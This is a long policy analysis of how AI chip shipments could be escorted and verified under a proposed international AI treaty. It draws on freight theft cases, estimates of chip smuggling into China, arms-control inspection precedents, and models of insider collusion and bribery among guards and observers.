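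Better locks and GPS devices pushed some thieves towards fraud more than a decade ago. Claims Journal (2013) described criminals who posed as truckers, loaded the goods onto their own trailers and drove away. Cornell says that "straight theft", in which criminals take goods from a truck, trailer or warehouse, still makes up 70% of cases, though experts cited in the 2013 article expected this kind of fraud to become the most common way of stealing freight. Fraud suits thieves who want one particular load, and it has declined much less than ordinary theft. CargoNet recorded 158 fictitious pickups in the second quarter of 2026, down from 165 a year earlier, while the incidents it classifies as theft fell from 488 to 378. By the third quarter, fictitious pickups made up about a quarter of all incidents.

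The frauds take three main forms:

- **Impersonation.** Criminals use the name and papers of a real carrier that knows nothing about the job. In 2026 a Manhattan grand jury indicted an alleged ring that had stolen nearly $5 million of goods this way, according to Verisk, whose analysts helped the investigators.
- **Purchase.** Criminals buy a carrier with a good reputation and take over its federal registration. The papers are genuine, so a check of the company's record finds nothing wrong.
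- **Account takeover.** Criminals get into the email or booking account of a legitimate company. They can then learn about valuable shipments, pose as someone the other parties trust and change the delivery details.

Account takeover is a particular problem for a sender that checks carriers carefully but only once. Verisk points out that a criminal who changes the delivery address after pickup can evade checks that cover only the choice of carrier. The driver may honestly believe the new address is correct. Police would then be looking for a dishonest driver, even though the culprit was never near the truck.

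Overhaul advises senders to vet brokers and carriers, check the identity of each driver and vehicle on arrival, and record both before releasing the cargo. For a chip shipment, the inspectorate could also fix the destination when it approves the transfer. Any change would then need a new approval through a separate channel, so that nobody could redirect a truck with a single fraudulent email. Criminals who buy a carrier would still pass an ordinary check, so a sender should ask when the company last changed owners.

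### Two escorts forced to stop

Some cargo owners pay for a private car to follow the truck. In August 2026, WIRED reported that criminals had defeated this precaution twice in recent months. The article's headline described cargo thieves "turning violent in pursuit of AI hardware", and its main source was Gerardo Pachuca, a former Los Angeles sheriff's detective who now advises companies on cargo crime.

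Both trucks were carrying hardware for AI data centres from Silicon Valley to Southern California, each followed by one escort car. Another driver hit one escort from behind and fled, and a vehicle struck the other escort and sent it into a spin. Nobody was hurt. Both trucks drove on and never arrived, and by mid-August nobody had found the truck drivers or the equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California* adds that investigators suspected both truck drivers of taking part. In both cases the carrier's registration number had recently changed hands.

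The evidence for these attacks is suggestive but thin. WIRED asked five state and local police agencies, and none confirmed the incidents. Because the investigations were still open, Pachuca withheld details that would have identified the cases. Two other people in freight security had heard of such attacks. J.J. Coughlin of the Southwest Transportation Security Council said an escort company had reported an attack while it was protecting "high-value technology", and Danny Ramon of Overhaul knew from police contacts about the car that was hit from behind.

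Overhaul had also warned its customers in June about what was probably the same theft. Truck News' *Security firm warns of new tactic targeting escort-protected shipments* (2026) reports that the escort's crew repeatedly tried to contact the truck after the crash but got no answer. At that time, investigators had not confirmed that the crash and the theft were connected. The warning makes the first case better supported than the second, although it is not independent of Ramon's account because both came from Overhaul.

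If the drivers were involved, the escorts had a nearly impossible job, because the driver controls the truck's speed and route. A private guard in the car behind can follow and call the police, but usually has no legal power to force a truck off a motorway, and trying to do so could kill someone. The guard can keep the truck in sight until police arrive, unless a collision prevents it. At 60 miles per hour, a truck with a 30-minute head start could be anywhere within 30 miles.

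The escorts still had some value. If the drivers were already part of the plot, the thieves presumably staged the crashes because an escort car that followed the truck all the way would have prevented the theft. A second escort car would have made the attack harder, but would have added the cost of another vehicle and crew.

A control room could also treat the loss of an escort as an alarm. Overhaul recommends clear procedures for any separation between truck and escort. Under one possible rule, the driver would have to go straight to the nearest agreed safe place, such as a police station, and the control room would call the police as soon as the truck turned elsewhere or the driver stopped answering. This seems better than ordering the driver to stop at once, because thieves could then halt an honest driver on an empty road just by attacking the escort.

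OST avoids much of this problem because its agents drive the trucks as well as the escort vehicles, and more than one person is always with the cargo. A private owner could copy part of this by putting a guard from another company in the cab. To steal the cargo, the driver would then have to bribe or overpower the guard, which is harder than driving away from a damaged car.

### The Nvidia shipment that left Oakland

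Police have confirmed they are investigating the theft of the Nvidia hardware that left Oakland. On 29 August 2026 a truck collected the six pallets for delivery to Fort Worth. ABC News' *$11.4M shipment of Nvidia cargo stolen in California heist* (2026) reports that the pickup went as planned and that the truck appeared to belong to a food transport company. Maxwell (2026), in *More Than $11 Million In Nvidia Hardware Stolen From Truck That Left Oakland*, adds that the truck carried the company's logo. Investigators lost track of the truck in San Bernardino County, Southern California. By early November they had announced no arrests.

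It isn't clear whether the truck belonged to the food company, whether someone had bought or copied the company's identity, or whether a genuine driver stole the load. The remedy depends on which of these happened, because an identity check at the dock might have stopped an impostor but not a genuine driver.

The victim reported the theft to Oakland police on 13 September, 15 days after the pickup. If the journey should have taken three days, the truck was by then 12 days overdue. It was too late for any police force to catch it on the road. The cheapest improvement would have been for someone in Fort Worth to raise the alarm within an hour or two of the expected arrival. Thieves would still have had up to three days, so a valuable load also needs regular position checks on the way.

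Olaf Groth, a business professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC News that an Nvidia "chip" costing $550,000 in the United States sells for $1 million or more abroad. That price fits an eight-chip server much better than a single chip. If the pallets held only such servers, they held about 20, with some 160 chips in total. An ordinary theft for profit could therefore give an unknown buyer several times the computing capacity at which the MIRI draft starts to require monitoring.

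### Smuggling without a theft

Many more AI chips have gone missing through sales than through robbery. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers get around the rules by having a company outside China buy the chips and pass them on, often through brokers. The manufacturer gets its money, the carrier delivers to the address on the order, and nobody steals from the owner, who is part of the scheme.

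Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. Its central estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's total computing capacity. The range overlaps the MIRI paper's earlier estimate.

Epoch AI reached its figure by estimating the flow of smuggled chips at both ends. The first method estimates how many chips leave legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI added up allegations from indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then lowered the total for claims that might be false or exaggerated and raised it for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of the diverted chips, with 25% as the central value. Each chip in a known case therefore represents four smuggled chips at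 the central value and ten at the lowest. The assumed detection rate adds more uncertainty to this method than any other assumption.

The second method starts with the market inside China, where selling the restricted chips is legal. The researchers multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold in a year. For 2024 they assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, most handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. They then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports.

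| Method | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving legitimate supply chains | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined range is narrower than either of the others because Epoch AI averaged the results of the two methods, so a high figure from one often offset a low figure from the other. Averaging works best when the methods' errors are unrelated, but these two draw on some of the same cases and news reports, so the true range is probably somewhat wider. Epoch AI's result agrees fairly well with earlier estimates from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk. This agreement provides less support than independent estimates would, because ChinaTalk built on the think tank's figures and Epoch AI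 borrowed part of its method.

Cargo theft is much smaller than chip smuggling. If all of the $150 million in losses that Overhaul has recorded had been H100s at $30,000 each, thieves would have taken 5,000 chips, less than 1% of Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling. Newer chips offer more computing capacity per dollar, but much of the stolen equipment was not chips. Rogelberg notes that Epoch AI did not attribute the smuggled chips to cargo theft. Stolen servers may still end up in the same markets as diverted ones, since they can fetch the same high prices abroad.

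The largest alleged cases show why escorts would do little against smuggling. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers through a front company, more than three times the value of all cargo theft CargoNet recorded in 2025. An armed escort could have taken each truck safely to the front company's warehouse, and a check of the serial numbers there would have found no discrepancy.

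In the other large case, a count at the destination raised suspicions. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia found servers and racks with only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference does not prove that the other 50,000 went to China, and the allegation has not been tested in court, but an inspector who compared purchases with installed chips would have known to ask where the missing ones were.

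## Who should escort AI chips

A chip convoy needs guards who can stop thieves, and it needs observers whose reports foreign governments will believe. The MIRI draft lets inspectors observe transfers but doesn't specify who would supply the drivers, guards and observers. States could divide these roles in at least six ways, and the hardest choice is whether to let any foreigners on the convoy carry weapons.

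### Six ways to divide the work

No treaty assigns these roles for chips yet, so the table gives the most natural assignment under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who drives | Who is armed | Who witnesses | Who may stop the convoy | Who is liable for a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host forces alone | Host-state staff | Host guards | Nobody from outside | Host commander | Host state |
| Host forces with rival observers | Host-state staff | Host guards | Observers from rival parties and the inspectorate | Host commander | Host state |
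| Mixed armed teams | Host-state staff | Guards from the host and a rival | The same guards | Whichever commander the two states agree on | Both states, in agreed shares |
| An international agency's own force | Agency staff | Agency guards | Agency staff | Agency commander | The agency, up to a fixed limit |
| Guards from a neutral state | The neutral state's staff | The neutral state's guards | The same guards | The neutral state's commander | The neutral state |
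| Private contractors under treaty supervision | Contractor's staff | Contractor's guards, if local law allows | Supervisors from the inspectorate | Contractor's manager or the supervisor | Contractor and its insurer |

The fifth column shows formal authority. In practice, the host state's police and army can stop any truck on its roads under all six arrangements.

Liability includes compensating the owner, which an insurer can do, and answering to the other states for the missing chips, which an insurer can't. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would hold the latest holder in the chain of custody responsible for a diverted chip. This gives everyone a reason to check a load before signing for it. But if the host's army took a truck from neutral guards, the guards would be blamed as the latest holders. The treaty should therefore hold the host responsible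 for any seizure by its own officials, whoever had signed for the cargo.

An international agency would usually be immune from lawsuits, so an owner whose servers disappeared could not simply sue it. The treaty would need to set up a claims procedure and a fund to pay compensation.

### Armed foreigners on national territory

A host government can keep armed foreigners out of its territory, so foreign guards need its consent. It can attach conditions to that consent, let it expire or withdraw it. Even with consent, the two sides have to settle three other matters.

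One issue is whether guards should have legal immunity. A guard who shoots a robber might face a murder charge in a local court. States that station troops abroad usually agree with the host country beforehand on which country may try the troops. Guards may hesitate when they need to act if they have no protection, but complete immunity may leave the family of a wrongly killed bystander without legal recourse.

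Guards also need permits for their weapons and ammunition in every country on the route. The British police who sailed with plutonium fuel in 1999 had to give up their guns near the Japanese coast for this reason.

The rules on using force are the most difficult. A host-state officer can order a driver to pull over, search a car and arrest an attacker, but a foreign guard normally has none of these powers. If men in police uniform order a convoy to halt, a host-state guard can call headquarters to check that they are real, while a foreign guard who opens fire may be killing genuine police officers.

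Unarmed observers are much easier to admit, and arms control treaties already have rules for them. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state that has been notified of an inspection team's arrival to let the team in immediately. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires states to issue visas to inspectors on an accepted list within 48 hours of an application, although that treaty is not in force. A similar limit would suit the MIRI draft, since an ordinary visa application could take the whole 14-day notice period.

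These rights need the support of national law, or a local official may refuse to honour them. An act of 2000 gave the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) the force of law in India, according to India's National Authority for the CWC. The act also requires an Indian enforcement officer to accompany the inspectors, observe all their verification work and clear up ambiguities. A chip treaty could copy this arrangement, which would give the host country its own witness if it later disputed an observer's report.

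### The UN Guards Contingent in Iraq

In 1991, Iraq accepted foreign guards on its territory within weeks. Tens of thousands of Kurds had fled the northern city of Dahuk after the government crushed an uprising in March, and the United Nations wanted to reassure them that they could return. In *Lettre datée du 30 mai 1991*, UN Secretary-General Pérez de Cuéllar (1991) sent the Security Council the two agreements that allowed the guards to deploy.

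Iraq signed the first agreement, on humanitarian aid, on 18 April, even though it had not accepted the Security Council resolution behind it. Talks about guards followed on 17 and 18 May. The first ten guards went to Dahuk on 19 May, six days before the two sides concluded the second agreement. It set these terms:

- The contingent could have at most 500 guards, with no more than 150 in any region.
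- Guards could move freely between the aid centres, transit camps and UN offices where they worked.
- Iraq would supply pistols or revolvers for some of them, and the UN would approve the model, calibre and ammunition.
- Iraq would appoint a chief liaison officer and another officer at each centre.
- The agreement would expire on 31 December 1991, and the parties would review it two weeks earlier.

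The first agreement also stated that nothing in it could infringe Iraq's sovereignty. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the guards were UN staff, not soldiers or police, which fell short of what the allied governments had proposed. The Los Angeles Times' *10 U.N. Guards Take Up Posts in North Iraq* (1991) reported that the first ten arrived with handcuffs but no weapons. Staffan de Mistura, the chief UN representative in the north, wanted them to be conspicuous: "They are 10, but they will appear to be 100."

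The UN could move quickly because it used existing staff and asked for little. Accepting Iraqi pistols avoided a dispute over importing weapons, but it left the guards dependent on the government whose behaviour worried the refugees. Guards with pistols could not have held off the Iraqi army anyway. American and allied troops in northern Iraq that spring probably did more than the guards to restrain the government. The contingent is therefore a good precedent for a visible foreign presence with a right to move and communicate, but a poor one for defending a valuable cargo.

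The host's consent should not expire before the programme ends. Consolidation could take two years under the MIRI timetable, and a host that had to renew its consent every few months could demand something new each time.

### What the IAEA and the OPCW can and cannot do

The two best-known inspectorates act as witnesses. Their inspectors can visit declared sites, count and measure what they find, take samples, apply seals and compare the results with a state's declarations. In Libya and Syria, they also checked cargo before it left. If they find something wrong, they report it to the governments that oversee their organisation.

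Neither the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) nor the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has an armed force. Their inspectors cannot arrest anyone, force open a gate or chase a truck, and they depend on the host country for safe passage. Their present mandates do not cover AI chips, because their founding treaties deal with nuclear material and chemical weapons. Their procedures for seals, notice and sampling would still be useful to a chip inspectorate.

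An inspectorate can sometimes receive stronger powers. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) required Iraq to place its weapons-usable nuclear material under the IAEA's exclusive control, for custody and removal. But Iraq had just lost a war, so the Council could impose terms on it. The United States and China can each veto a Council resolution, so neither would have to accept such terms for its own chips.

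### How the six arrangements compare

The ratings below are judgements based on these precedents and on the earlier cases.

| Arrangement | Protection from thieves | Assurance to rivals | Legal feasibility | Secrecy | Speed | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host forces alone | Good | Very poor | Easy | Good | Fast | Mostly existing forces |
| Host forces with rival observers | Good | Good | Moderate | Fairly good | Fairly fast | A few foreigners per convoy |
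| Mixed armed teams | Uncertain | Good | Very difficult | Poor | Slow | Two trained forces |
| An international agency's own force | Fair at first | Fairly good | Difficult | Fair | Very slow | A whole new force |
| Guards from a neutral state | Fairly good | Fairly good | Difficult | Fair | Slow | Few suitable states |
| Private contractors under treaty supervision | Fair | Depends on the supervisors | Moderate | Poor | Fast | Flexible, but uneven in quality |

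The advantage of a mixed armed team is that its American and Chinese guards would watch each other closely. But they would need a single commander in an ambush, and neither government is likely to let the other's officer decide when its people shoot. Each side would also learn how the other trains and fights.

An international force would avoid that rivalry, but the inspectorate would have to recruit and equip it from scratch. If its guards needed as much training as OST's agents, they would not be ready by the draft's 120-day deadline.

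Neutral guards could start sooner if a state already had them, but few states have trained convoy guards to spare and the trust of both Washington and Beijing. Neutral guards also offer less protection than data centres in neutral countries. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes such data centres, under the joint control of the state being checked and the state doing the checking. These would keep the hardware out of the suspected state's reach, whereas neutral guards on that state's own roads would not.

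Contractors can start quickly, and a host country may find it easier to license a local firm than a foreign army. But the recent thefts of AI hardware show how easily subcontractors and impostors get into commercial transport. There is also little existing supervision to build on. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* discusses accrediting private auditors to check exported chips and notes that no such system exists yet. Contractors make most sense for small loads in countries without a suitable guard force, with inspectors present at loading and unloading.

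### Why the host should guard and rivals should watch

The best general arrangement is for the host state to provide all armed protection and for rival parties to provide the witnesses. Host guards already have permits, radios, local knowledge and legal powers. Foreign guards would add little protection against thieves, and they could not stop the host from seizing the shipment. Harack and colleagues note that a foreign state can guard a site as it guards an embassy, but the host can still seize it by force.

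The division also makes failures easier to judge. If thieves take the cargo, the host's guards have failed and the host must answer for it. The observers took no part in the defence, so they have no mistakes to hide when they report what they saw. If a rival's guards had helped defend the truck, each government could blame the other's guards.

Remote checks cannot replace human escorts. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that checking a chip's location by signal reveals little during shipping and storage, before it is installed. Video is cheaper than travel, but a host could stage the scene or use AI to fake the feed.

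Observers should come from a rival government as well as the inspectorate. Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which a state or international body checks for itself, from indirect verification, in which it relies on a go-between such as a national regulator. They expect the verifying state to prefer direct verification because the information is more reliable. The MIRI draft already provides for the United States and China to run their own verification efforts alongside the inspectorate's. The warships off Syria showed that rival powers can watch one shipment without serving under one command.

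### Objections to rival observers

A host can exclude observers by refusing their visas or sending them home. Iraq resisted UN inspectors for years. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* records that the Security Council condemned Iraq in 1997 for continued violations of inspectors' access and restricted travel by Iraqi officials. It also records that the UN agreed in 1998 on special procedures for inspecting eight presidential sites.

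Even if a state excludes observers, other governments learn something from the exclusion. If the rules forbid convoys from leaving without observers, a departure without them is itself a violation, and nobody has to prove that chips are missing. Staff at the receiving site could also treat the load as unverified until inspectors had recounted it. These measures work well against a state that wants its chips approved and running again, but less well against one that is content to delay. They also leave the draft's exception for emergency transfers open to abuse.

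Hosts may also fear spying. An observer on a 600 km drive might pass military bases, and could use a radio that the host cannot block to send more than convoy reports. Harack and colleagues are optimistic about inspectors inside data centres, who would see little beyond the building's layout, the hardware and its connections. They point out that Cold War inspectors worked at missile sites, which were much more sensitive, after long negotiations about what they could see. They also advise states to keep AI hardware away from military assets.

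A convoy can follow similar rules. The host can choose a route that avoids sensitive places, and the university or company can remove its data drives before the observers arrive. The observers' radio could send only the convoy's position and a few fixed messages, such as "halted" or "seal broken". If the rival supplied several identical radios, the host could pick one for the journey and take another apart to look for hidden functions. Some risk would remain because the observers would remember what they saw.

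Smaller states have a more serious complaint, which is that the draft lets the United States and China each veto the inspectorate's decisions. It also requires the inspectorate to give both countries everything it learns, unfiltered. A university in Brazil might therefore have to reveal to two foreign powers exactly what hardware it owns and when that hardware will be in transit.

Scher and colleagues defend a small governing council because it can act quickly, and they expect it to grow. Scher and Thiergart add that verification is easier when fewer governments host the chips. These points justify watching the largest owners closely, but they are weak reasons for sending American and Chinese observers to every small state. A fairer rule would let a small state choose observers from a list of several nationalities, and would put its own citizens on some American and Chinese convoys. Harack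 and colleagues mention a comparable practice in finance, where states send experts to assess one another's compliance. The two big powers would lose some direct evidence about small loads, but that seems acceptable in return for wider membership.

### Moving 512 H100-equivalents over 600 km

Suppose an American university has a cluster of 512 H100s in 64 eight-chip servers. The chips cost about $15.4 million at 2025 prices. The MIRI timetable requires a cluster of this size to move to a consolidation site, which is 600 km away in the same country. With one crated server per pallet, the load fills three trailers.

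| Day | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Notice goes to the inspectorate, with the destination and all serial numbers | The university, through a federal agency |
| 1 to 10 | The list is compared with sales records, and the transfer is approved | The inspectorate |
| 1 to 10 | Two observers are named from a list that Washington has already accepted | The Chinese government |
| 13 | Servers are tested, switched off, opened, counted and sealed in crates | University technicians, with four observers |
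| 13 | The commander signs for the sealed trailers | The federal guard force |
| 14 | The convoy drives to the site | Federal drivers and guards, with the observers |
| 14 | The site manager signs for three trailers with intact seals | The consolidation site |
| 15 | Crates are opened and every chip is counted again | Site technicians, with the observers |
| 15 | The site manager signs the final receipt, and every party gets a copy | The consolidation site |

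Twenty-one people travel with the shipment. Each of the three trucks has two drivers. Eight armed guards ride in two escort vehicles under one commander. Two observers from China and two from the inspectorate follow in two cars, with one observer from each side in each car. An American official, who serves as an in-country escort, drives each of these cars. Only the four observers are foreigners, assuming that the inspectorate does not send Americans, and none of them is armed.

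The best time to test the servers is before the university switches them off, while they still have power and cooling. A test can reveal non-working replicas like those alleged in the Supermicro smuggling case. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes an indictment alleging that the defendants showed inspectors replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers while the real servers were already in China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. The observers should therefore also check the technicians' identities against names they received in advance.

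Counting takes most of the time. If two pairs of observers work in parallel and each pair takes 15 minutes per server, they finish all 64 in eight hours. The drive takes another eight hours at an average of 75 km/h, so the second count must wait until the next morning. Guards and observers stay with the sealed trailers on both nights.

Only the commander can stop the convoy, and only for safety, a breakdown or an attack. The observers report every stop and stay with the cargo. If they lose sight of a trailer, they report a break in custody, and the site keeps that load switched off until the recount is complete.

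The university is responsible for the chips until the commander signs, the federal government while they are on the road, and the site after it accepts the seals. The university owns them throughout. If a truck disappears, the federal government pays the university for the loss and explains it to the other parties. The government ordered the move and chose the guards, so the university should not bear the cost.

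### The same load across a border

Now suppose the site is in Canada, with the border 250 km from the university. The two countries and the inspectorate should agree on the route, custody and receipt. They should also agree that customs officers will not open the crates at the border, or will open them only with the observers watching and new seals ready.

The American guards cannot take their weapons into Canada without Canadian permission. The simplest solution is to hand over the cargo at a secure yard next to the border. Canadian guards arrive first, so the cargo is always protected. The sealed trailers stay closed while Canadian tractors and drivers replace the American ones. Both commanders check the seals with the observers and sign the same form, and responsibility passes to Canada at the time written on it.

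The observers travel the whole route, so they need Canadian visas and immunity before the convoy leaves. Otherwise, no observers would accompany the chips for the last 350 km. Seventeen Canadians replace 17 Americans at the yard, so the trip involves 38 people in total.

The United States might also want to send someone, since the servers still belong to an American university. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state whose facilities on another state's territory are being inspected chooses the in-country escorts, and the host state may add its own. An unarmed American official could likewise travel on with the Canadian convoy. If the trucks had to pass through a third country, its government would also need to provide guards and admit the observers, and a single refusal would block the route.

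## Preventing collusion by escorts and interference by the host state

Of the 21 people on the American convoy to the consolidation site, 17 would work for the United States government. They could stop one another from stealing servers, but a government order could lead all 17 to help steal them, and adding more American guards would not remove that risk.

### Why headcount is a poor guide

Suppose a diversion stays secret only if all n people take part, and each is corruptible with probability p. If each person's corruption is independent of the others', the probability that all of them collude is pⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 4, this is one in 100 million, so the expected number of failures over 10,000 shipments is 0.0001.

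Now add a small probability b that something corrupts the whole team at once, such as an order from above, a shared political loyalty or a threat to their families. The probability of collusion becomes

b + (1 − b)pⁿ.

If b is only 0.001, the expected number of failures over 10,000 shipments rises to about 10.

| People who must collude | Expected failures without a shared cause | Expected failures with b = 0.001 |
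|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 |
| 2 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 10 |
| 8 | Almost zero | 10 |

When escorts can fail from a shared cause, adding a second person prevents about 99 failures. Adding a third and fourth prevents only one more, and adding another four prevents almost none. Halving b would prevent five.

Four escorts can guard a shipment much more reliably if they work for governments with opposed interests. Suppose two work for the host state and two for a rival. Each pair has a 0.001 probability of failing together from a shared cause, and the two pairs fail independently of each other. Each pair then fails in about 11 of 10,000 shipments, but the expected number in which both pairs fail is 0.012. Even if the host ordered its own pair to cheat every time, the rival's pair would go along with it in only about 11 shipments.

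Nobody has measured p or b for real convoys, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers. The two governments might also make a deal. For example, the United States and China could agree to overlook each other's diversions. This risk is a good reason to include observers from the inspectorate and other states.

### Insiders who acted together

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects security failures from banks, armies, intelligence agencies and nuclear sites. In one database it cites, about 10% of the crimes involved several insiders. Yet when researchers surveyed nuclear security experts, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

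In 2004, opening the vault of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland required two managers to work together. Thieves dressed as police officers took both managers' families hostage, and the managers helped them steal £26 million. The two-person rule failed because the thieves could put the same pressure on both people.

In 1984 two Sikh bodyguards killed the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, after a violent government crackdown on Sikh separatists. One was a long-serving favourite and the other had recently joined. Officials had suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but Gandhi refused because it would look like discrimination. Most Sikh guards were presumably loyal, and excluding guards by religion or ethnicity is unfair to the loyal ones. For chip convoys, the parties can choose observers from different governments so that the observers have opposed interests, which doesn't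 require judging anyone's private beliefs.

Vetting schemes such as the American Human Reliability Program mainly lower p. They reduce b much less because, as Bunn and Sagan point out, no background check can prevent people from acting to protect their families.

The new bodyguard is also an example of how extra guards can create danger. In the database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that the rush to add guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001 could increase the risks it was meant to reduce. He gave three reasons:

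- **Common-mode error.** An added guard may be an insider who can defeat everyone else's protection.
- **Social shirking.** People make less effort when they think somebody else is watching.
- **Overcompensation.** An organisation that feels safer may take more risks.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of these three hypotheses. Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* replied that Sagan's argument shows only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. This seems right for chip convoys, where eight guards are clearly better than two against armed robbers, though they don't make the convoy four times as hard for the host government to corrupt.

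Observers can shirk, just as guards can. Before an American army officer killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, two offices of a counterterrorism task force each believed the other was monitoring his emails to a suspected terrorist, but according to Bunn and Sagan, neither was. If two observers share a car behind three trailers, each should therefore be assigned specific trailers to watch and a separate log to fill in.

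### Observers who cover for the people they watch

An observer may also collude with the guards. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models this problem with three parties: a principal who wants a job done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal. On a chip convoy, the other treaty states would be the principal, the host's guard force would be the agent, and the observer would be the supervisor.

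If secret payments are impossible, a fixed salary is enough to get honest reports, because the supervisor gains nothing by lying. Secret payments can give the supervisor a reason to lie. In one of Tirole's examples, a factory supervisor checks a sample of a worker's output for faults. The principal would like to pay the worker less when there are more faults, so the supervisor and the worker can agree to report fewer and share the extra money. If the principal can observe only whether the goods arrive, the supervisor's reports are worthless, and hiring a supervisor is a waste of money.

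The hidden reward for collusion is often a favour. Tirole mentions defence contractors who give jobs to officials they have dealt with, and workers who avoid causing trouble for a foreman who protects them. An observer who spends months with the same guards might ignore a broken seal to stay on good terms with them, without taking money.

The supervisor becomes useful again if the principal can measure the result independently and pay accordingly. For chips, the recount at the destination provides this measurement. Observers' bonuses should depend on whether their reports match the recount, because a bonus that depended on every chip arriving would give them a reason to hide losses.

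Even a well-chosen bonus can tempt people to fake the result it rewards. At Y-12, a Tennessee plant that stores weapons-grade uranium, the guard contractor earned $2.2 million in bonuses for excellent scores in mock attacks. Inspectors later found that managers had told the guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings the attackers would target. People whose pay depends on the result of a recount should therefore not carry it out alone.

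Observers can also be bribed in advance not to monitor. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to include this kind of bribe. In their model, the principal can ignore the danger if monitoring takes little effort and is likely to produce information. Convoy checks should therefore be quick and produce evidence, such as a photograph of each chip's serial number, so that a skipped check would leave an obvious gap in the record.

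### What it takes to refuse a bribe

A simple calculation shows how much pay and punishment can protect against bribery. Suppose the diverted cargo is worth V to the briber, who must buy off m people. The briber will spend at most V, so if they share it equally, each gets at most V/m.

Someone who accepts also faces a loss L, such as prison and the end of a career, with probability q. The bribe is then worth V/m − qL. Someone who refuses and reports the offer receives a reward r. Refusing is at least as good as accepting when

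r + qL ≥ V/m.

A truck carrying 25 eight-chip H100 servers would hold $6 million of cargo at 2025 prices. If each person had a 50% chance of being caught and would then lose the equivalent of $2 million, each person's expected loss, qL, would be $1 million.

| People the briber must buy | Largest equal bribe | Smallest reward that makes refusing as good |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3 million | $2 million |
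| 4 | $1.5 million | $500,000 |
| 6 | $1 million | None |

Better detection can replace the reward. If the chance of being caught, q, rose to 75%, four people would need no reward. But q is the chance of catching a particular person, so a recount that shows a loss but not who was responsible is not enough. Signed counts at each handover would raise q.

The number of people who must collude, m, may also be much smaller than the number of people on the road. In the California thefts of AI hardware, the thieves may have needed help only from the truck drivers, because crashes removed the escort cars. If every observer's report passes through one radio operator, a briber may need to bribe only the operator. Giving each observer a separate radio raises m without adding anyone to the convoy.

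The condition works reasonably well against thieves but fails when a state offers the bribe. A government that wants chips for secret AI training may value them far above their resale price. If it would pay $100 million for the same truckload, four people could each get $25 million, and the reward for refusing would have to be $24 million.

The host's police and courts can also protect the people who accept. For the host's own guards, qL falls to almost nothing, and refusing may cost them their jobs or their freedom. If P is the penalty for refusing, the condition becomes

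r + qL ≥ V/m + P.

If the penalty P is large enough, the government does not need to offer its guards any money. The Northern Bank thieves also used a penalty that no realistic reward would have outweighed.

Foreign observers are harder for the host to bribe because their own government can prosecute them when they return. The host could offer them residence as well as money, but an observer with a family and a career in another country would have much to lose by staying.

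### Five ways to make collusion harder

**Random assignment** prevents corrupt people from choosing to work together. If 3 of 60 observers are corrupt and a draw picks two, the chance that both are corrupt is one in 590. The host and the rival could each submit a secret number before seeing the other's, and use the sum to pick names from a list, so neither side could control the draw. Drawing the names late also leaves kidnappers little time to find the families of those chosen. Random assignment requires a larger pool of trained people, some of whom will be waiting for work on any given day.

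**Rotation** breaks up long relationships, which Tirole considers one of the main ways people enforce secret deals, because people do each other favours when they expect to meet again. But colleagues who have just met are less likely to notice that somebody is behaving strangely. It makes sense to change the pairings more often than the staff, so that observers keep their jobs for several years but seldom work with the same partner or guard unit twice in a row.

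**Late disclosure of routes**, perhaps two hours before departure, leaves a corrupt driver or observer little time to help outside thieves prepare an ambush. It also gives honest drivers less time to study the road and local police less time to get ready. The planners still know the route well in advance, so they need the closest supervision. Bunn and Sagan describe how Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence analyst who spied for Russia, could search the bureau's database for his own name to check whether he was under investigation. Late disclosure does not protect against the host state, which chooses the route.

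**Separate reporting lines** prevent one official from suppressing bad news. David Kay, who led IAEA inspection teams in Iraq, recalled in Yale-UN Oral History's *Interview with David Kay* (2000) that he sent a daily report to both the IAEA in Vienna and a UN commission in New York. This later caused so much trouble between the two organisations that he was ordered to stop, but he ignored the order. Separate reports will sometimes contradict each other, and a host could exploit the confusion. A simple rule would be to recount whenever reports disagree about the number of chips or the state of a seal.

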